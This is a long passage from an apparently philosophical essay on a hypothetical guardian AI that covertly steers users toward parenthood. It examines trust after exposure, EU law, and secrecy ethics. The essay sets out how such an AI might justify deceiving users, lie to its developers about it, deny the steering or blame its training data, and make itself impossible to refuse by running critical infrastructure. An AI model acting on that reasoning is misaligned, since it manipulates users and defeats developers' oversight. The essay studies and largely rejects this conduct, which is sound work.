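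Two Italian trials registered by Barigozzi, Montinari and Righetto could eventually add better evidence. *Family, Gender, and Ideology* (2025) is an experiment on how ideological appeals affect fertility intentions, and *Knowledge about Fertility, Information Provision, and the Demand for Fertility Policy* (2025) is on information and support for pronatalist policies. The researchers do not seem to have published results from either.

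Peru is the clearest case of births moving against the aim of an exposed programme. Women there had more children after the sterilisation campaign came to light. But they were avoiding the clinics that supplied contraception, so distrust alone could raise births. Distrust of an AI is less likely to have such a direct effect, because people don't need an AI to avoid having a child and most don't need one to have a child.

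### Worried about births, but against being pushed

People can also share a guardian AI's worry and still not want it to interfere. Pew Research Center's *Growing share of Americans say fewer people having kids would negatively impact* (2025) reports a September 2025 survey of 8,750 American adults. In it, 53% thought that fewer people choosing to have children would harm the country, up from 47% a year earlier. Yet 56% said the federal government should have no role in encouraging people to have more children, while 32% wanted it to have a major or minor role. Since 53% and 56% add up to 109%, at least 9% of respondents must hold both views, and the true share is probably much higher.

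Women, who would bear the children, were more likely than men to want no government role (63% compared with 48%). Even among Republican women, the figure was 58%. But the question was about a government acting openly, and some people who reject a federal role may object to government more than to encouragement. They might mind less if the encouragement came from a private company's chatbot, but it's hard to see why they would mind less if it were secret.

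Helping parents is more popular than encouraging people to become parents. Patrick Brown, who favours pro-family policies, discussed a Yahoo and YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies. Only a third of Americans in the poll wanted the government to give people greater incentives to have children, but 79% approved of free pre-kindergarten. The most common reason childless people gave for not having children was being single. Neither steering nor anger about it would directly change whether people are single.

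### What people might do

People would most likely stop using the AI, or stop asking it about their lives, but keep their plans for children. Most of the shoppers who had kept their books still kept them after learning that a chatbot had been promoting them. Choosing a book is a poor model for choosing to have a child, but plans for children are probably more stable, because couples usually make them together over months or years, for reasons unrelated to a chatbot. If so, births would fall only by the number that the steering had been adding.

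Some people might instead postpone having children or refuse to have them, in protest. Even a small protest could outweigh the gain from steering. If exposure led two women in every hundred to have one child fewer than they would have had without the AI, a total fertility rate of 1.40 would fall to 1.38, a loss twice as large as the gain in the earlier rough calculation. Refusing to have children would also frustrate the AI's aim far more directly than closing an account. But it would be a great sacrifice for anyone who wanted a child. People who had already decided against children could join the protest without changing their plans, so thousands of angry declarations online might represent very few lost births.

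Postponement would be easier, and so probably more common. If many women waited a year, the total fertility rate would dip and then recover, and newspapers might mistake the dip for a boycott. For some women, the delay would matter a great deal. If the 34-year-old in the running example hadn't yet had a child, she might wait three years to be sure she wasn't acting on the assistant's steering, and then find that she could no longer conceive.

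### Whose wish is it?

She might also hesitate without being angry. She notices that she wants a child, remembers a year of conversations with the assistant, and can't tell whether she would have wanted one without them. Searching her memory may not help, because if Galasso is right about the Italian women, a message can change what people do years later even when they remember nothing in particular about it.

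One reply is that nobody's wishes are entirely their own. Parents, friends, films and advertisements all influence whether a woman wants children, and she doesn't disown the wish because her sister's charming baby encouraged it. But her sister wasn't choosing her words to get her to have a child, and the woman could see her sister's enthusiasm and allow for it, whereas the assistant hid its purpose.

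A more practical reply is to ask whether she still wants a child now that she knows about the steering. If she reads accounts by parents who regret having children, talks to people she trusts, waits a few months and still wants one, she has good reason to treat the wish as hers, wherever it came from. This test isn't perfect, because an assistant that influenced her for years may also have influenced her idea of a good life, which she uses to judge the wish. But the same is true of an upbringing, and people sometimes reject what their parents taught them.

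She could also consider that, on the rough numbers, only one child in 141 would owe its existence to the steering. Most women could reasonably dismiss the doubt on that basis, but it would be harder to dismiss for someone the AI had picked out as nearly undecided. Suppose half of such women would have had a child anyway, and the AI changed 30 answers in every hundred from discouraging to encouraging. If one in five of the women who got a changed answer had a child because of it, 56 women per hundred would become mothers instead of 50, and about one in nine of those mothers would have had her child because of the AI.

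If exposure made people less sure of their own wishes, it would tend to reduce births even if they were as fond of children as before. A woman who can't decide whether to have a child, and who uses contraception in the meantime, doesn't have one. Doubt could also spread to people who had never used the assistant. In the survey of 616 Chinese women, those who believed that pro-birth messages influenced others tended to see support for the policies as normal. After an exposure, the same belief might have the opposite effect, and a woman whose friends were all having babies might wonder whether the AI had influenced them.

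The doubt might also pass quickly. Most people don't spend much time examining where their wishes come from, and someone who badly wants a child is unlikely to give up on having one because of a news story. The doubt might last longer for people who were close to undecided.

### The children already born

People can lose trust in the AI within a day, but exposure can't undo the births that steering has already caused, and many of those children will have children of their own. For an AI aiming for more births, being found out after 30 years is therefore much better than being found out after one.

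The gain would shrink, however, unless something else raised the birth rate. If each generation were still about two-thirds the size of the one before, a million extra children would add about 670,000 people to the next generation, 440,000 to the one after that, and 130,000 to the fifth generation after their own. Steering that stopped after 30 years would have delayed the decline slightly, and people would still have to solve the problem another way, perhaps while refusing AI help.

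For most parents, the news would probably change little at home. A mother who loves her eight-year-old doesn't need to know why she decided to have him. A parent who already regretted having children would have a harder time. She might feel relieved to have an explanation, or more trapped because she could no longer tell herself that she had at least chosen this life. Couples could also fall out if one partner had consulted the assistant and then persuaded the other to have a child.

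A boy who exists only because of the steering can't say that it made him worse off, because without it he would never have been born. The philosopher Derek Parfit made this puzzle famous as the non-identity problem. If the boy's life is good, it is hard to name any harm the AI did to him by helping to cause his birth, though it may still have wronged his mother by deceiving her. Many people exist because of failed contraception or a chance meeting, and few of them mind. The boy might mind more about having been part of somebody's plan, particularly if classmates had a rude name for children born in those years.

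He would almost certainly never know whether the name applied to him, and his mother wouldn't know either.

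## What would a guardian AI lose along with people's trust?

A guardian AI would have to protect humanity from dying out through disease, war or accident, as well as through too few births. It would need people's help, and much of that help would depend on their believing that it means well by them.

A guardian AI would need people to be candid with it. Many people already tell chatbots private things. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 American adults, 20% said they used chatbots for medical advice and 10% for emotional support. If thousands of users in one city asked about the same strange cough, that might be the first sign of an epidemic. After the steering was exposed, people would probably hold back intimate details first, since the assistant had used those to steer them. A woman who thinks she might be pregnant might not mention it when she asks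 about a fever. The assistant would then give her worse advice, and it couldn't tell which users had left something out.

A guardian would also need people to follow demanding advice before they could check it, such as staying away from work or taking a new vaccine, and it would need governments and companies to let it operate. In 2023 an order from Italy's data protection authority led OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks. That dispute was about privacy, a much smaller matter than secretly influencing who has children. AI companies also have little goodwill to lose. ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) reports a CNN poll in which 69% of Americans trusted them "a little" or "not at all" to do what is best for users.

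### A warning in a later epidemic

Suppose the steering came out five years ago, and the assistant now detects a new virus in the city where the woman in the running example lives. It advises everyone to stay at home for two weeks, and it is right. Before the warning, she would have put the chance of a serious epidemic at 10%. If she thinks the assistant would warn her of nine serious epidemics in ten, and would raise a false alarm 5% of the time when there was none, its warning should raise her estimate to

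(0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 67%.

But she knows that it once misled her for the good of humanity, and it might be doing so again, perhaps to keep couples at home together. If she thinks hidden reasons like this raise the rate of false alarms to 20%, the same warning brings her estimate to only 33%. The assistant is as good at spotting viruses as before, but she now thinks this one is probably not serious.

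She might stay at home anyway, to be safe. The course of the epidemic depends on how many other people do the same. Suppose each infected person would normally infect 1.5 others, and people who follow the advice pass on 60% fewer infections. If 70% of people follow it, the average falls to 1.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.87, and the epidemic shrinks. If only 40% follow it, the average is 1.14, and the epidemic grows. After ten rounds of infection, 1,000 new cases would fall to about 250 with 70% compliance, or rise to about 3,700 with 40%.

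These numbers are invented. The health ministry could repeat the warning to people who no longer listen to the assistant, but it would first have to confirm the warning, preferably with evidence from another source. If each round of infection takes five days and nobody changes their behaviour, new cases will more than triple during 15 days of checking.

People could still reasonably believe some of what the assistant said. If a virus harmed unborn babies, as Zika did in Brazil in 2015, and the assistant advised women to put off pregnancy, they could reasonably believe it, because the advice would go against its known aim of getting people to have children. If it said pregnancy was safe during the epidemic, they would have good reason to ask someone else.

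### Baier's test

The philosopher Annette Baier observed in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that we give discretion to the people we trust. She lets a plumber decide how to clear her drains, taking his skill and lack of ill will for granted even though he could do great damage in her basement. An assistant has similar discretion when a woman asks whether she would regret not having a child, because it chooses which of many true things to mention.

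Baier's main example is an old-fashioned father who leaves his children's care to their mother. If he learned that she was secretly raising them to overturn his values, he would sensibly stop trusting her, even if she loved them. He would suspect that her aims conflicted with his and that she would sacrifice his concerns to her own. Similarly, the guardian AI may care about the woman's happiness, but if it would put the birth rate ahead of her wishes, she has reason not to trust it with those wishes.

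Baier judges whether such a relationship is morally decent by asking whether it would survive each side knowing what the other relies on. Love and shared concerns usually pass this test. A patient who learns that her doctor counts on her honesty has no reason to become less honest. Reliance on ignorance or gullibility usually fails, because people tend to become less ignorant once they learn that somebody is counting on it. The assistant relied on the woman's belief that its answers were even-handed. Telling her so would have destroyed that belief, so the relationship fails Baier's test even if nobody ever finds out.

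Baier allows exceptions. Citizens can properly trust intelligence officers who rely on their not knowing certain secrets, and a guardian AI might claim the same exception. But citizens know that intelligence services keep secrets, and roughly why, while the woman had no idea that her assistant was keeping any. Baier also worried that her test considers only two people at a time, although whom we trust depends on whom others trust. This matters a great deal for a chatbot with millions of users. The woman trusted the assistant partly because her friends did, and they would hear the news on the same day.

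The test also counts against a relationship that lasts only because one side can threaten the other. After exposure, people might keep the guardian running but watch everything it did and threaten to shut it down. Baier thinks a father who had only threats left would be wise to take away nearly all of the mother's discretion. A guardian with no discretion could still answer people's questions, but it couldn't decide what to investigate or whom to warn.

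### How trust recovers after a lie

People may also be slow to give that discretion back. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. In his research on nuclear power, bad news had changed people's stated trust far more than good news did. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found the same pattern among 396 people in Britain asked about genetically modified food. They also considered another explanation, that people who already dislike such food find bad news about it more convincing.

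Two surveys in *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) found that people's reactions to news about the nuclear or food industry depended on their initial trust in the industry as well as the kind of news. A popular assistant might therefore keep people's trust after a report that its answers were slightly biased. But Fujimori's supporters had trusted him too, and the effects in Peru lasted at least 17 years.

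*Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) reports an experiment that separated the damage done by a lie from the damage done by bad behaviour alone. Its 262 participants, nearly all aged 19 to 22, played seven rounds of a game with an anonymous partner. In each round, a participant could keep $6 or pass it to the partner, in which case it tripled to $18 and the partner decided how much to give back. The experimenters had scripted the partner to give back nothing in the first two rounds and a fair $9 in every later one. Before the first two rounds, half of the participants also received notes in which the partner falsely offered to return $12.

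Everyone therefore saw the same selfish behaviour followed by the same fair behaviour, but the partner had lied to only half of them. Among participants who received no further messages, the lie made no difference in round three, when trust was low in both groups. By round six, those who had not been lied to were far more willing to pass the money again, while those who had been lied to were 36 percentage points behind. Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust harmed by deception never fully recovers. Seven rounds are too few to establish this, since their long-run gap of 37 points is an extrapolation with a wide margin of error.

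Before round three, some partners promised to return $9 every time from then on. The promise raised the share of participants who passed the money by 58 percentage points when the partner had not lied before, but by only about 7 when the partner had lied. An apology made no clear difference, though it was short and didn't mention the lie.

Losing a few dollars to a stranger is much less serious than learning that an adviser had a hidden aim for one's family. The assistant also misled people by leaving things out rather than by making false promises. But the game made trust easier to recover in one respect, because participants learned that their partner had been fair even in rounds when they had refused to pass the money. Someone who stops asking the assistant about her life won't find out how fairly it would have answered.

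### Proving that it has stopped

Research on robots gives similar results. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) describes an experiment in which no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored trust after a robot had let people down three times. According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), people lose more trust in a robot that breaks a promise than in one that fails again after a simpler attempt to repair trust. Visible improvement seems to work much better. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) cites research in which people came to trust a system more than they had at first, after it had shown real improvement.

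But a robot that keeps dropping boxes can show that it has stopped, whereas honesty is harder to demonstrate. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a navigation experiment in which trust recovered best when the explanation blamed a robot's failure on outside factors, and worst when it blamed a lack of integrity. Schweitzer and colleagues mention an earlier study of a job candidate accused of filing an incorrect tax return. People trusted her more after an apology if the accusation was incompetence, but more after a denial if it was dishonesty. An exposed guardian would therefore have an incentive to deny the steering or blame its training data, which would be a second lie that auditors might also uncover.

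Suppose the AI stops steering people and truthfully says so. A system that was still steering, only more carefully, would say the same thing. If both are equally likely to say it, people can't use the statement to tell which kind of system they have.

Outsiders could supply better evidence. The audit described earlier has an 80% chance of catching a tilt from 50% to 55%, and a fair assistant has a 95% chance of passing it. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the assistant has stopped and that it is still tilting its answers this much. If it passes the audit, she should lower her estimate that it is still steering from 50% to

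(0.5 × 0.20) ÷ (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 17%.

If the AI passes a second audit with new answers, she should lower her estimate to about 4%. But if she suspects a tilt to only 51%, the first audit would miss it about 91% of the time, so a pass should lower her estimate only from 50% to 49%. Auditors could reassure people that heavy steering had ended, but they couldn't rule out a slight tilt, or a model that behaved well only when it detected a test.

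The developers could delete the model, train a new one, and let outsiders examine both. Whether users would accept this may depend on whether they think character can change. *How Implicit Beliefs Influence Trust Recovery* found that people who believe moral character can change are more likely to trust someone again after an apology and good behaviour than people who believe it is fixed. Engineers can change a model much more thoroughly than anyone can change a person. But if the new model has the same friendly voice, users may feel that they are still talking to the AI that deceived them.

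### Suspicion of honest systems

People who gave up on the exposed assistant could turn to a different AI, unless they distrusted that one too. Smith and colleagues' participants trusted AI assistants in general less after talking to a manipulative one. Two larger studies suggest why this spillover might be worse for AI than for people.

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) had about 720 Americans read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software on company equipment to have an excuse for falling behind. People who read this about a chatbot rated chatbot assistants in general as more likely to act immorally, at 3.93 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.74 among people who read about a chatbot that behaved normally. When the culprit was human, the reputation of human assistants suffered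 about as much. In a second study, with 684 people, the assistant was named Ezal, and participants rated all AIs and all humans instead of just assistants. Misconduct still made people think worse of the whole group when the assistant was an AI, but no longer did when it was human.

Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, similarly found across 13 studies of AI in government that people generalised more broadly from an AI's failure than from a human official's. These studies didn't test deception, and Manoli and colleagues measured moral judgements of an invented case without measuring whether anyone stopped using AI. Still, in the epidemic, what one company's assistant had done might make people suspicious of another company's honest system that helped a hospital decide whom to treat first.

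Some of that suspicion would be reasonable. If one system trained to protect humanity had concluded that it should secretly encourage births, others with similar training might have too. Their developers would have much the same trouble as the exposed company in proving that their systems could be trusted, although they had done nothing wrong.

### Would European law forbid the steering?

Governments could also withdraw a guardian's permission to operate. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A company that breaks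 the rule can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The AI's hidden aim and one-sided answers look like deceptive techniques even though each statement was true, because the European Commission's guidelines on the ban cover misleading as well as false information. The company couldn't easily excuse itself by saying the AI came up with the plan on its own, because the ban covers systems that have the effect of distorting behaviour, whether or not that was their objective. According to the Act's preamble, the company need not have intended harm either. The company's lawyers might still argue that nobody had been "purposefully" manipulative.

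They would have a better argument about the size of the effect, because most women in the running example would have made the same decision anyway. If the assistant had singled out nearly undecided users, it would be easier to show that it had appreciably impaired their judgement. Article 5 separately bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, which do not include being unsure whether to have a child.

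Harm would probably be the most disputed point. An unwanted nudge towards parenthood that changed nothing probably wouldn't count, because the Act requires some harm beyond the manipulation. The case would be stronger if the nudge led to a child, because the Act's preamble mentions serious effects on physical health, psychological health and financial interests. Pregnancy can damage a woman's health, and motherhood often lowers her earnings for years. She can't reverse the decision, though she may also be delighted with her child.

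Courts have disagreed about a related question, whether parents can claim the cost of raising a healthy child born after a failed sterilisation. In *McFarlane v Tayside Health Board* (1999), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused the parents that cost but allowed the mother to claim for the pain of pregnancy and birth. German courts have awarded parents the cost of raising the child. The parents in these cases had decided against another child, whereas the woman in the running example was unsure. If she was glad to be a mother, it would be hard to call the outcome a significant harm to her.

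A regulator might do better to consider all the users together. By the earlier rough estimate, steering a million women would lead to about 10,000 extra births. If only 1% of those births caused serious complications, the steering would have harmed a hundred women, even though nobody could identify them among all the mothers who had complications. Since the Act covers harm that is reasonably likely, this seems the best argument that the ban applies. Nobody appears to have tested that argument in a case like this.

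American law looks less promising for the mothers. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, expect people harmed by AI companions to have difficulty suing for damages, because the courts offer little for purely emotional or financial harm. State laws against deceptive business practices might help, but no precedent exists yet. European authorities can order a banned system off the market, which would hurt a guardian AI far more than a fine paid by its owner.

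### Using what one distrusts

Even so, people might go on using the assistant. Pew Research Center found that the share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, although it had changed the wording of its question. In the 2026 survey, according to ABC News, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and only 16% expected a positive one. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports a Quinnipiac University poll in which the share using AI for research rose from 37% to 51% in about a year. Only 21% trusted AI's information most of the time or almost always, a share that had hardly changed, despite the article's title.

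Dependence might even make people obey in an emergency. In a 2016 experiment at Georgia Tech, all 26 participants followed a robot through a building during a staged fire alarm, although it had just guided half of them badly. But the robot had seemed incompetent, not deceitful, and they had only seconds to decide. The polls didn't test reactions to deceit either. They covered the accuracy of AI's information, which a user can often check, and AI's effects on society, but not whether people would confide in an assistant they believed was working against their wishes. A guardian could keep nearly all its users and still lose the candour and cooperation it needed in an epidemic.

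A guardian AI could protect itself against that loss by becoming harder to refuse. If it ran the hospitals, the power supply and the payment system, it could learn what it needed without asking and cut off people who ignored its advice. Knox and colleagues warn that companies or governments could use centrally controlled AI companions for coordinated manipulation, and that companies could also influence people who don't use companions, through friends who do. A guardian with this much power would lose much less if its steering were exposed.

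The AI would also have become a ruler, because it would no longer need people's consent to protect them. They couldn't stop it by withdrawing that consent, even if it had misjudged what they need protecting from.

A guardian AI could operate without each user's consent and still not be a ruler. People depend on water companies and central banks without individually agreeing to it, and few would call a water company a ruler. But regulators can inspect a water company, and a government can replace its managers. A guardian AI under similar control would still need the consent of parliaments and regulators, and exposure of its secret steering would endanger that consent too.

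Some people might accept an AI ruler if they thought the alternative was extinction. But such a ruler would have less need for secret persuasion, because it could openly pay people enough to have children, or order them to. It might still hide its aim to avoid an argument, and the people it governed would then have even less chance of correcting its mistakes.

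## Can a policy be right if it works only while it is secret?

The idea of rulers secretly managing births is about 2,400 years old. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates describes an ideal city whose guardian class would be bred as selectively as hunting dogs. The best men should sleep with the best women as often as possible, and the worst with the worst as seldom as possible. Lots drawn at festivals appear to decide who mates with whom, but the rulers rig the draw, so a man who does badly blames his luck instead of them. Socrates compares such lies to a medicine that rulers may give for their subjects' good.

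Plato's rulers also decide how many couples to match, allowing for deaths from war and disease, so that the city stays about the same size. A guardian AI would have a similar aim, though Plato's methods are far harsher. His city takes babies from their parents and doesn't rear those of the worst couples, whereas the woman in the running example can ignore the advice, choose her own partner and bring up her own child. Nobody in the *Republic* exposes the lottery, but the city still declines, because the rulers one day miscalculate the right time for births and nobody outside their circle can check their sums.

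Secrecy alone doesn't make a policy wrong. A surprise party also works only while it is secret, but most people are pleased when they find out, and everyone knows that friends organise such parties. A policy is much harder to defend if people would resist it if they knew about it.

### Sidgwick's argument for secrecy

Henry Sidgwick, who condemned letting humanity die out even if people were content to do so, also gave the best-known defence of policies that are right only while they are secret. In *The Methods of Ethics*, he argued that an act may be right if it stays secret, even if it would be wrong to do it openly. Philosophers call this doctrine esoteric morality.

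His argument starts from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. Ordinary rules, such as telling the truth and keeping promises, usually promote happiness, but sometimes an exception would promote it more. In a community of enlightened utilitarians, everyone would accept the exception as part of a more complicated rule, and nobody would need to hide it. But if most people heard that lying is sometimes right, they might lie whenever it suited them, and the harm to a useful rule could outweigh the good of improving it. A utilitarian who finds a justified exception must therefore consider who will learn of it.

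Pomona College's *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine* reprints several conclusions that Sidgwick drew from this. He held that it may be right to do something and recommend it privately, though it would be wrong to advocate it openly. It may be right to teach one group what it would be wrong to teach another. If someone can reasonably expect perfect secrecy, it may even be right to do what it would be wrong to recommend in private. Sidgwick thought it useful that ordinary people reject the idea that secrecy can make a bad act good, so he concluded, in a published book, that utilitarians should keep this doctrine secret too. The philosopher Bernard Williams said that Sidgwick had pursued such consequences "with masochistic thoroughness".

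A guardian AI could reason the same way. It could hold that giving balanced advice is a good rule, that a slight exception for parenthood might save humanity, and that announcing the exception would make it ineffective and lead people to doubt the rest of the advice. The AI could be open with a community that shared its aim, but those people would presumably have the children without being steered. The AI would also have to hide its belief in esoteric morality, so if its developers asked whether it would ever deceive people for the good of humanity, it would have to say no.

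### The case for publicity

Immanuel Kant proposed nearly the opposite test in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795). He thought an action that affects other people's rights is unjust if admitting the principle behind it would defeat its purpose by making everybody resist. He added that passing the test doesn't prove an action just, since someone with overwhelming power has no need to hide anything. An AI ruler that openly ordered people to have children could pass the test and still be a tyrant.

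In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls required moral principles to be public. He asked which principles people would choose to live under if they didn't know their own place in society, and he assumed they would choose on the understanding that everyone would know the principles and know that others accepted them. This is the best-known form of the publicity condition, which requires that people could openly acknowledge a moral rule or policy to those it governs. Rawls didn't claim that the condition follows from the meaning of morality, only that it is reasonable.

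His condition allows some secrets. A society can publicly accept that police officers may use unmarked cars without knowing which cars they are. A guardian AI would need a public principle of the same kind, perhaps that AI systems may tilt their advice about parenthood when births are low. Once people knew this, they would discount the advice.

Williams objected to the kind of society Sidgwick's doctrine suggests. He and the economist Amartya Sen called it "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. The officials know the real principles and give the population simpler ones. They can debate a policy with each other but not with the people it affects, so they easily persuade themselves that what suits the empire suits everyone. A guardian AI that reached its conclusion alone would not even have colleagues to disagree with it.

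Sidgwick could reply that secrecy is necessary only until people become more enlightened. Piper (1978), in *Utility, Publicity and Manipulation*, argued that the need for secrecy would never end. She drew on a puzzle by D. H. Hodgson about a society in which everyone is a utilitarian and knows that everyone else is. Keeping a promise does good partly because the other person expects it. But the other person will expect it only if she thinks that keeping it would do the most good, which depends on whether she expects it. This circularity gives neither person a reason to start, so promising could never become a practice, and Hodgson thought the same of telling the truth. Other philosophers replied that people could rely on habits they already had. Piper answered that this assumes the practice whose possibility Hodgson had questioned.

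Piper's argument about manipulation is persuasive even without that puzzle. She imagines a utilitarian who reveals his convictions to a friend. The friend then knows that all his advice serves a larger goal, so he may recommend one thing to get her to do another. Piper borrows a distinction between calculation, in which someone controls his own behaviour to get a result, and manipulation, in which he bypasses the other person's reason. Business partners can calculate without manipulating each other because they openly share a goal. She argues that calculation becomes manipulation when people don't share the goal. This would explain how the same assistant can be a good adviser about tax and a manipulator about parenthood. The woman and the assistant both want a correct tax form, but she never agreed to have a child for the sake of humanity.

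Parents manipulate small children too, and Piper thinks they are right to, because it helps the children become independent adults. The utilitarian she criticises can't expect the people he manipulates to become independent, and has to treat himself as "the only adult in a community of children". A guardian AI would be in much the same position, because it would have to steer each new generation if people stayed content with few children. Piper's utilitarian calculates about everything, whereas the AI might be candid about every subject except children. But its users couldn't know that this was the only exception.

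### The defence of secrecy

De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2010), in *Secrecy in consequentialism*, accept much of what Sidgwick's critics find shocking. They defend consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their outcomes, and argue that esoteric morality is a necessary part of it. For example, asking people to give 10% of their income may raise more for the poor than asking for everything they can spare, because the larger demand makes them cynical. If so, in their view, it is right to recommend 10% in public while giving more oneself. In another example, a general secretly spares a deserter with two small children and has the records destroyed. The army would fight much less well if soldiers heard that fathers could desert unpunished, but if nobody finds out, the family is better off and nobody is worse off.

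De Lazari-Radek and Singer's hardest case is a surgeon who could let one patient die on the operating table, without arousing suspicion, and use his organs to save four others. They say that killing the patient would be right if the surgeon could count on perfect secrecy. They think it seems monstrous because real surgeons can't count on secrecy, and because patients need to trust their doctors.

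They reply to Rawls that we shouldn't use a definition to dismiss the real moral question of whether an act can be right if it does the most good only while it stays secret. They do accept that, for consistency, anyone who acts in secret should be willing to let others act in secret in similar circumstances. A guardian AI would therefore have to accept that another AI, equally confident that overpopulation threatened humanity, could secretly steer people towards having fewer children.

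De Lazari-Radek and Singer also explain why openness is usually better. A society needs trust, rulers who can't consult the people affected make mistakes, and elites come to think themselves superior. People deceived about the reasons for a rule don't learn to think about them. Most people also want others to be honest with them, and on a version of utilitarianism that aims to satisfy people's preferences, that wish counts even if they never discover the deception. If friends flatter our work and we never find out, our lives go worse on this view, though we feel no different.

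The secrets in their examples are also much smaller than a guardian AI's. The general has to trust one or two officers and the surgeon acts once, but the AI would have to keep its secret through millions of conversations over generations. Sidgwick's boldest conclusion applies only where someone can reasonably expect perfect secrecy, and the AI could not.

The doctrine also makes its supporters harder to believe. Singer once argued that people should give away everything they could spare, but in a later debate he suggested about 10%. His opponent, the economist Caplan, cited the 2010 paper in *Singer and the Noble Lie* and concluded that Singer was almost certainly pretending to be moderate. One commenter thought Singer had only changed his emphasis. A denial from Singer would not settle the question, because someone who was pretending would also deny it.

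Brad Hooker's reply, *Publicity in morality* (2010), points out that if we judge everything by its results, an act can be right even though other people ought to blame, and even punish, the person who did it. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept this odd consequence. They hold that when someone's justified secret comes out, the public should sometimes be hostile, because otherwise people would stop believing in the rule. On that view, the public could be right to be furious with a guardian AI even if it had done nothing wrong.

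De Lazari-Radek and Singer agree that people should generally follow the best public rules, and that nobody deserves blame for doing so. Hooker (2016), in *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules*, argues that because we normally blame people for doing wrong, public rules should also determine what is wrong if they determine who deserves blame. Secret steering would then be wrong if the best public rules forbid advisers to mislead people. De Lazari-Radek and Singer can answer that blaming is an act to judge by its results, like any other, so the argument will persuade only those who think that blame has to be deserved.

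A guardian AI might claim that rules made for people don't apply to it. De Lazari-Radek and Singer discuss an imaginary world with one genius and a million people who can follow only very simple rules. Hooker admits that a single code for everyone is less compelling when minds differ so much, and says that rule-utilitarians have had in mind people of roughly similar intelligence. But an AI that understands population trends better than any demographer doesn't necessarily know better than a woman whether she should have a child.

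In an earlier book, Hooker allowed people to break the rules to prevent a disaster. De Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that this exception allows secrecy again. In their story, a soldier who is a genius rightly abandons a hopeless position, while his comrades obey a rule to stay and probably die. If he told a television crew his real reason, other soldiers would stop obeying the rule and the country would fall, so he has to lie. Extinction would surely count as a disaster. But an AI could rely on this exception only if nothing it did openly could prevent extinction, and it would have time to try open methods first.

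Eggleston (2013), in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, argues that even the weakest form of the condition begs the question against consequentialists. That form rules out only theories that could require everyone to stop believing them. People can't stop believing a theory at will, so a theory can require this only by requiring acts that would bring it about, such as changing what schools teach. Anyone who forbids those acts regardless of their results has already assumed that consequentialism is false.

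Eggleston also thinks the condition demands too much. Any morality that requires people to prevent disasters when they can do so with little sacrifice violates it. We can imagine a disaster that could be prevented only in a way that also made everybody stop believing in that morality, and people would still have to prevent it. Even Kant's theory fails, because we can imagine someone who could avoid lying only by doing something that made everyone abandon the theory. A theory passes only if it puts preserving people's belief in it above every other duty, including the duty not to kill innocent people. Eggleston considers such theories unreasonable.

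Eggleston concedes that such cases are unlikely, and that a publicity condition limited to the actual world might still be useful. That weaker condition is the relevant one for a guardian AI. He gives good reason to think that no sensible morality can rule out secrecy in every imaginable case, but this doesn't justify misleading millions of actual people about their own families. His argument also concerns secret moral theories, whereas the assistant hides a plan. Its users might know that it was a consequentialist without knowing that it wanted them to have children.

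### Self-defeating and self-effacing

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit distinguished between self-defeating and self-effacing theories. A theory is self-defeating if people who follow it achieve its aims less well than they otherwise would. For instance, utilitarians who recalculate before keeping each promise may make everyone less happy, because nobody can rely on their promises. A theory is self-effacing if it implies that people ought to believe some other theory. A theory can be self-effacing because it is self-defeating. If people who simply keep their promises produce more happiness than utilitarians do, utilitarianism implies that people should give up utilitarianism.

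Williams argued that people are better off not believing utilitarianism, whether or not it is true. If it is true, it is probably better for people not to believe it, and if it is false, it is certainly better for them not to. Eggleston accuses Williams of confusing truth with usefulness, since "better" means more useful in the first half of the argument and more accurate in the second. Parfit argued that utilitarianism could still be true even if believing it were harmful.

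A guardian AI's plan could be self-effacing, meaning that it works partly because the woman doesn't know about it, without being self-defeating. This would be the case if she never learned of the plan and it helped humanity survive. But if exposure makes survival less likely, the plan is self-defeating even for an AI that cares only about human survival. Suppose that AI systems willing to deceive people whenever it seems useful protect humanity less well than systems that never do. Then an AI that wants humanity to survive has reason to become honest and to stop considering case by case whether deception would help.

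A plan is self-undermining if it works against its own aim, which can mean three things. Covert steering would be self-undermining in the causal sense if it reduced humanity's chance of surviving, in the justificatory sense if it could not be justified to the people it governs, and in the constitutive sense if it destroyed part of what made humanity worth saving.

### The causal sense

The steering causally defeats itself if the harm from exposure, weighted by its likelihood, would reduce humanity's chances of survival more than the extra births would improve them. A utilitarian, a Kantian and the AI itself would all agree that a plan to save humanity is a bad one if it makes extinction more likely.

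The best reply to the objection that discovery would defeat the plan is that the AI might keep its secret, or that people might forgive it. Where discovery would defeat the plan, the AI could also answer the objection by hiding its steering better. If exposure were the only problem, better concealment would make the steering more acceptable. Most people would probably think concealment made it worse, which suggests that they object to more than the risk of exposure.

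### The justificatory sense

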